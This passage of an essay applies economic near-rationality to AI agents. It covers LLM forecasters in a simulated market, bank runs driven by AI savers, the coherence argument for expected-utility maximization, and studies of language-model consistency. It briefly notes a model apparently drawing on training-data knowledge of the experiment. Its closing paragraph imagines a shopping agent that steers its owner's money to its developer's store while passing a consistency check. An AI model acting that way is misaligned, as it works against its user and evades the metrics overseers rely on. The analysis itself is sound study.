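| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

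Both newcomers, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60. When this earned them little, they switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned more than they did, and bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously, which slowed the bubbles but earned it less. In this market, the agent that was better at pursuing its reward made prices less stable.

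The reward measures forecasting accuracy, and no agent traded, so a profit-seeking trader might behave differently. Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it, so it probably knew something about the original experiment from its training data. Six agents are also a very small market, so each forecast has a large effect on the price.

In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, as in Akerlof and Yellen's model, other agents' responses enlarge a mistake. But most of the behavior Saxena and colleagues observed was not near-rational. The Qwen agents earned only about 30% of the maximum because their forecasts were often badly wrong. Saxena and colleagues cite neither of the 1985 papers.

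### AI agents that remove human inertia

AI agents could also disrupt a market by correcting mistakes that the market relies on. A saver with $5,000 in an account that pays 1%, when other accounts pay 4%, loses $150 a year. This loss is first-order because it is proportional to the gap in interest rates, so the saver isn't near-rational in the strict sense. Still, many people would accept the loss rather than spend an afternoon changing banks. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make searching and comparing prices much easier, and an agent that checked interest rates every day would have no reason to leave the money where it was.

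A hypothetical bank has 100 in deposits, on which it pays 1%, and 5 of its owners' money. It has lent all 105 for ten years at 3%. Market interest rates then rise to 4%. If savers stay at 1%, the bank earns about 2 a year. If it has to pay them 4% to stay, it loses almost 1 a year. If they all leave, it must sell its loans, which are now worth about 96.5 because buyers can earn 4% elsewhere. The last savers to withdraw would then lose money unless deposit insurance covered them.

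An agent that expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first, so withdrawals are strategic complements. If many savers used copies of one model, the copies could move their money almost simultaneously. Each saver would be choosing correctly, but the bank could fail because its loans had depended on savers who didn't choose correctly.

In Akerlof and Yellen's model, removing inertia makes employment steadier. If AI agents reset prices and wages for 95% of firms, a 1% rise in the money supply raises employment by only 0.39% with the parameter values used earlier, compared with 2% when no firm adjusts.

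## How closely an AI agent must approximate expected-utility maximization

AI safety researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI agents will act as if they maximized expected utility. Their main reason is the coherence argument, according to which agents whose choices fit no utility function accept avoidable losses, so capable agents will come to act like expected-utility maximizers. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with an example about pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

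Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They start with a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. Then they swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences finds acceptable at each step but that is certain to leave it worse off.

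Yudkowsky also gives an example with gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will get one of the first two options if they win a coin toss, and nothing if they lose. Before the toss, their overall chances are 50% for the $1 million and 45% for the $5 million, so they pay a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If they win the toss, the $1 million is now certain, so they pay another penny to switch back.

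An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: it prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: its preference between two gambles stays the same if both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

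The pizza preferences violate transitivity, and the preferences over gambles violate independence. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to look like an expected-utility maximizer "at least approximately".

### Doubts about the coherence argument

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk, however tiny, of some terrible outcome, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss.

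Bales also doubts that full protection from money pumps is worth the effort. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money to fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so its developers might do better to teach it about financial markets. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive, and such boards survive in competitive markets.

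The coherence argument also predicts little about an AI agent unless we know something else about its goals, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, someone who pays to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple might value having each fruit at a particular time.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. An agent that can't rank A against B might swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down, a rule they take from Elliott Thornley. They also cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, making fully rational choices requires an impractical amount of computing.

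Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI agents toward expected-utility maximization, without necessarily bringing them very close to it.

### Why the pressure may weaken

Akerlof and Yellen's result suggests how the pressure on an agent to maximize expected utility might weaken as its errors shrink. Suppose an agent's choice differs from the best one by x, which lowers its payoff by ½cx², where c measures how sharply the payoff curves. A small correction then raises the payoff by about cx per unit of correction, so correcting an error of 0.01 slightly gains a tenth as much as making the same correction to an error of 0.1. If each unit of correction uses computing or training worth k, the agent should stop correcting at an error of k/c.

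Small errors are also hard to detect. Developers who compare two versions of an agent by their average performance need a number of trials proportional to 1/L² to detect a loss of L. Because the loss is quadratic in the error, an error half as large takes sixteen times as many trials to detect.

Bales doesn't cite Akerlof and Yellen. Applying their result about second-order losses to AI coherence is an inference that also relies on two claims from other people. Yudkowsky holds that avoidable losses are a reason to expect coherence, and Bales holds that the benefits of coherence must outweigh its drawbacks.

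If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, k falls a hundredfold and so does the remaining error. More capable agents could therefore come very close to maximizing expected utility, though each further improvement would benefit them less.

### Repeated losses and exploiters

Repetition alone doesn't change the relative size of a small loss, since a firm that loses 0.04% of its profit every year loses 0.04% of its total profit. The loss matters more when agents reinvest what they earn. An agent that falls behind a rival by 0.04% in each round of reinvestment will be half the rival's size after about 1,700 rounds. A firm that reinvests annually would take many centuries to fall that far behind, but an automated trader could do so quickly. Repetition also makes a one-time correction more worthwhile. If an agent makes a hundred times as many decisions of the same kind, the largest error worth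 leaving alone shrinks to a tenth of its previous size.

Exploiters are a more serious problem for the inference, because they can turn a second-order loss into a first-order one. Suppose an agent will pay up to $0.52 for a lottery ticket worth $0.50. If it meets sellers whose prices are spread evenly between $0 and $1, it overpays only 2% of the time, by a cent on average, and so loses an average of $0.0002 per seller. An exploiter would charge $0.52 every time, and the agent would lose $0.02 per ticket, a hundred times as much. Halving the agent's error would cut its average loss to ordinary sellers by three quarters but its loss to the exploiter only by half. With the exploiter, each cent of error the agent removes saves it a cent per ticket, however small the error already is.

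Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proved a general result for group probability judgments and for choices that vary at random. When bets are limited in size, the largest sure gain from betting against such behavior equals the distance between that behavior and the nearest behavior that the rational model allows.

Preference cycles raise the same problem more directly. In the pizza example, the agent has no best slice to be close to, so the envelope theorem doesn't apply. Suppose an agent will pay the difference in value between two options, plus a small extra amount s whenever the swap follows the cycle. Over one loop of three swaps, the differences in value cancel and the agent has paid a net 3s. This loss is first-order in s, and the exploiter can repeat the loop.

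Still, a small s produces a cycle only among options whose values lie within 2s of each other. An exploiter has to find such options, and Bales adds that it must know the agent's preferences and be able to supply the goods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets protect people who don't maximize expected utility. An agent could also stop trading once it noticed that it had the same slice but less money.

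The pressure toward coherence is therefore probably strongest where someone is looking for inconsistencies, as in financial trading. Elsewhere, small inconsistencies could last much longer. Bales similarly suggests that AI agents may act like expected-utility maximizers mainly where others are likely to exploit them.

### What a small violation of an axiom allows

Chambers and Echenique (2026) calculate in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* how far an agent can be from expected-utility maximization if it violates an axiom only slightly. They measure each gamble's utility by comparing it with a simple gamble that gives either the best prize or the worst. If an agent finds a gamble as good as a 40% chance of the best prize, the gamble's utility is 0.4.

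An expected-utility maximizer that assigns utilities of 0.4 and 0.8 to two gambles must assign 0.6 to a fair coin toss between them. Suppose an agent's utility for any mixture of two gambles is within v of the weighted average of its utilities for those gambles. Chambers and Echenique prove that if there are d + 1 prizes, some expected utility function lies within d·v of the agent's utilities.

With three prizes and v = 0.02, the gap is less than 0.04. The agent might overrate its favorite gamble by up to 0.04 and underrate the best one by up to 0.04, so its choice is within 0.08 of the best according to that expected utility function.

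This bound applies to an axiom about reducing compound gambles to simple ones. For a relaxed version of independence, Chambers and Echenique prove only the looser bound (d + 1)²·v, which is 0.18 in the same example. The agent's choice could then fall short by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Well-known human inconsistencies can look small by this standard. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 82% of people in an experiment preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 83% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These majority preferences violate the independence axiom. In a standard model of such choices, raising the 25% chance to 27% would remove the inconsistency, at least for these four gambles.

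The bound becomes useless when there are many outcomes. For a gamble over 51 outcomes with v = 0.02, it reaches 1, the whole range of the utility scale. An AI agent acting in the real world faces far more than 51 possible outcomes, although it may group them into a few categories.

Chambers and Echenique also assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, so their theorems don't apply to the pizza cycle or to the incomplete preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend.

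### Small losses and large differences in action

An agent whose utility is close to the maximum may still act quite differently from a maximizer. If the loss is quadratic with curvature c, an agent that gives up L in utility can err by as much as √(2L/c), which is proportional to the square root of the loss. For the monopolist described earlier, losing 0.3% of profit allows a 5.5% change in output, and losing 8% allows a 28% change.

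When an agent chooses many things at once, its choices can differ most from a maximizer's where changing them affects its payoff least. If the payoff curves a hundredth as sharply in one direction as in another, the same loss permits an error ten times as large. A delivery robot that cares only about speed could choose either of two equally fast routes, even if one disturbed thousands more people. Knowing that the robot was almost perfectly rational wouldn't help predict which route it would take.

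An agent that gives up a tiny part of its own objective can sometimes help other people a great deal, as the monopolist does by charging 49 instead of 50. But near-rationality alone doesn't determine whether the agent's departures from exact maximization help or hurt them.

### Consistency tests of language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews tests of whether language models make consistent choices. In one of the earlier studies, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. Its average score on the Critical Cost Efficiency Index was above 0.997 in all four kinds of decision they tested, higher than the scores of human subjects in comparable experiments. A score of 0.997 means that some utility function ranks each choice at least as high as anything the model could have bought with 99.7% of its budget.

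The index measures the cost of inconsistency, so fairly large errors can have little effect on it. Suppose a buyer's utility is the square root of the product of the amounts of two equally priced goods. The best choice is to buy equal amounts, but buying 7.7% too much of one and 7.7% too little of the other wastes only 0.3% of the budget.

The index also tests whether choices fit some utility function, which need not be an expected utility function. Someone who always buys three tickets that pay on heads for every ticket that pays on tails gets a perfect score of 1. But whenever heads tickets cost more, swapping the two amounts would give the same chance of each prize for less money, so no expected-utility maximizer who likes money would behave this way. In three experiments with over 1,000 people each, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, found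 that people with high scores on the index varied widely in how close they were to expected-utility maximization.

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger language models have more coherent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested that claim in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took statements from the 2025 study and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

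When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Against the unrelated statements, they passed the consistency test in only 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for an untuned base model to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's result from 41% to 59% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%. Size did not reliably predict consistency, since the mini version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full version with or without reasoning.

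A single changed answer out of 20 can make a model fail this test, and curves that move steadily in one direction fit the results well, so many of the reversals are probably small. But a model passes if it always chooses the same side, regardless of the differences between versions. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, which probably helped its score. Ajayi and colleagues didn't measure how much a model would lose through its inconsistencies, so their results don't show whether it is near-rational.

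*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms of expected-utility theory and found that models that reason before answering comply with them more often. However, the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximize money, so these tests measure how well a model pursues a given goal. In a separate test without such an instruction, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, still chose between gambles and certain payments almost exactly by their expected value.

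Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. That could matter, because Chambers and Echenique show that their approximation fails for an agent that always assumes the worst of several possible probabilities. Such an agent's violations of independence grow in proportion to the stakes. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble. Yet emotional prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly consistent within one prompt but have quite different preferences under another.

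Some studies that Andrews reviews support the coherence argument more directly. Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that inconsistent language models are vulnerable to money pumps. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast more accurately also made its forecasts more consistent, although they didn't train for consistency.

Andrews proposes that developers could also penalize inconsistency during training. The choice of penalty affects whether the pressure to correct errors fades as they shrink. If a model gives heads a 52% chance and tails 50%, someone can sell it a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if it occurs, collect $1.02, and make a sure profit of $0.02. This profit is proportional to the error, so a penalty based on it keeps up the pressure. With a penalty based on the cost-efficiency index, the pressure fades for small mistakes around a smooth optimum, because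 the waste the index measures is second-order.

Neither penalty would detect a consistent bias. Suppose a shopping agent always spends 54% of its owner's budget on one good, though the owner would be happiest with 50%. It gets a perfect score on the cost-efficiency index, because a slightly different utility function explains all its purchases. If a million people use copies of it, their demand for that good is 8% too high at any given price. An agent that spent everything at its developer's own store, whatever its owner wanted, could score just as well.
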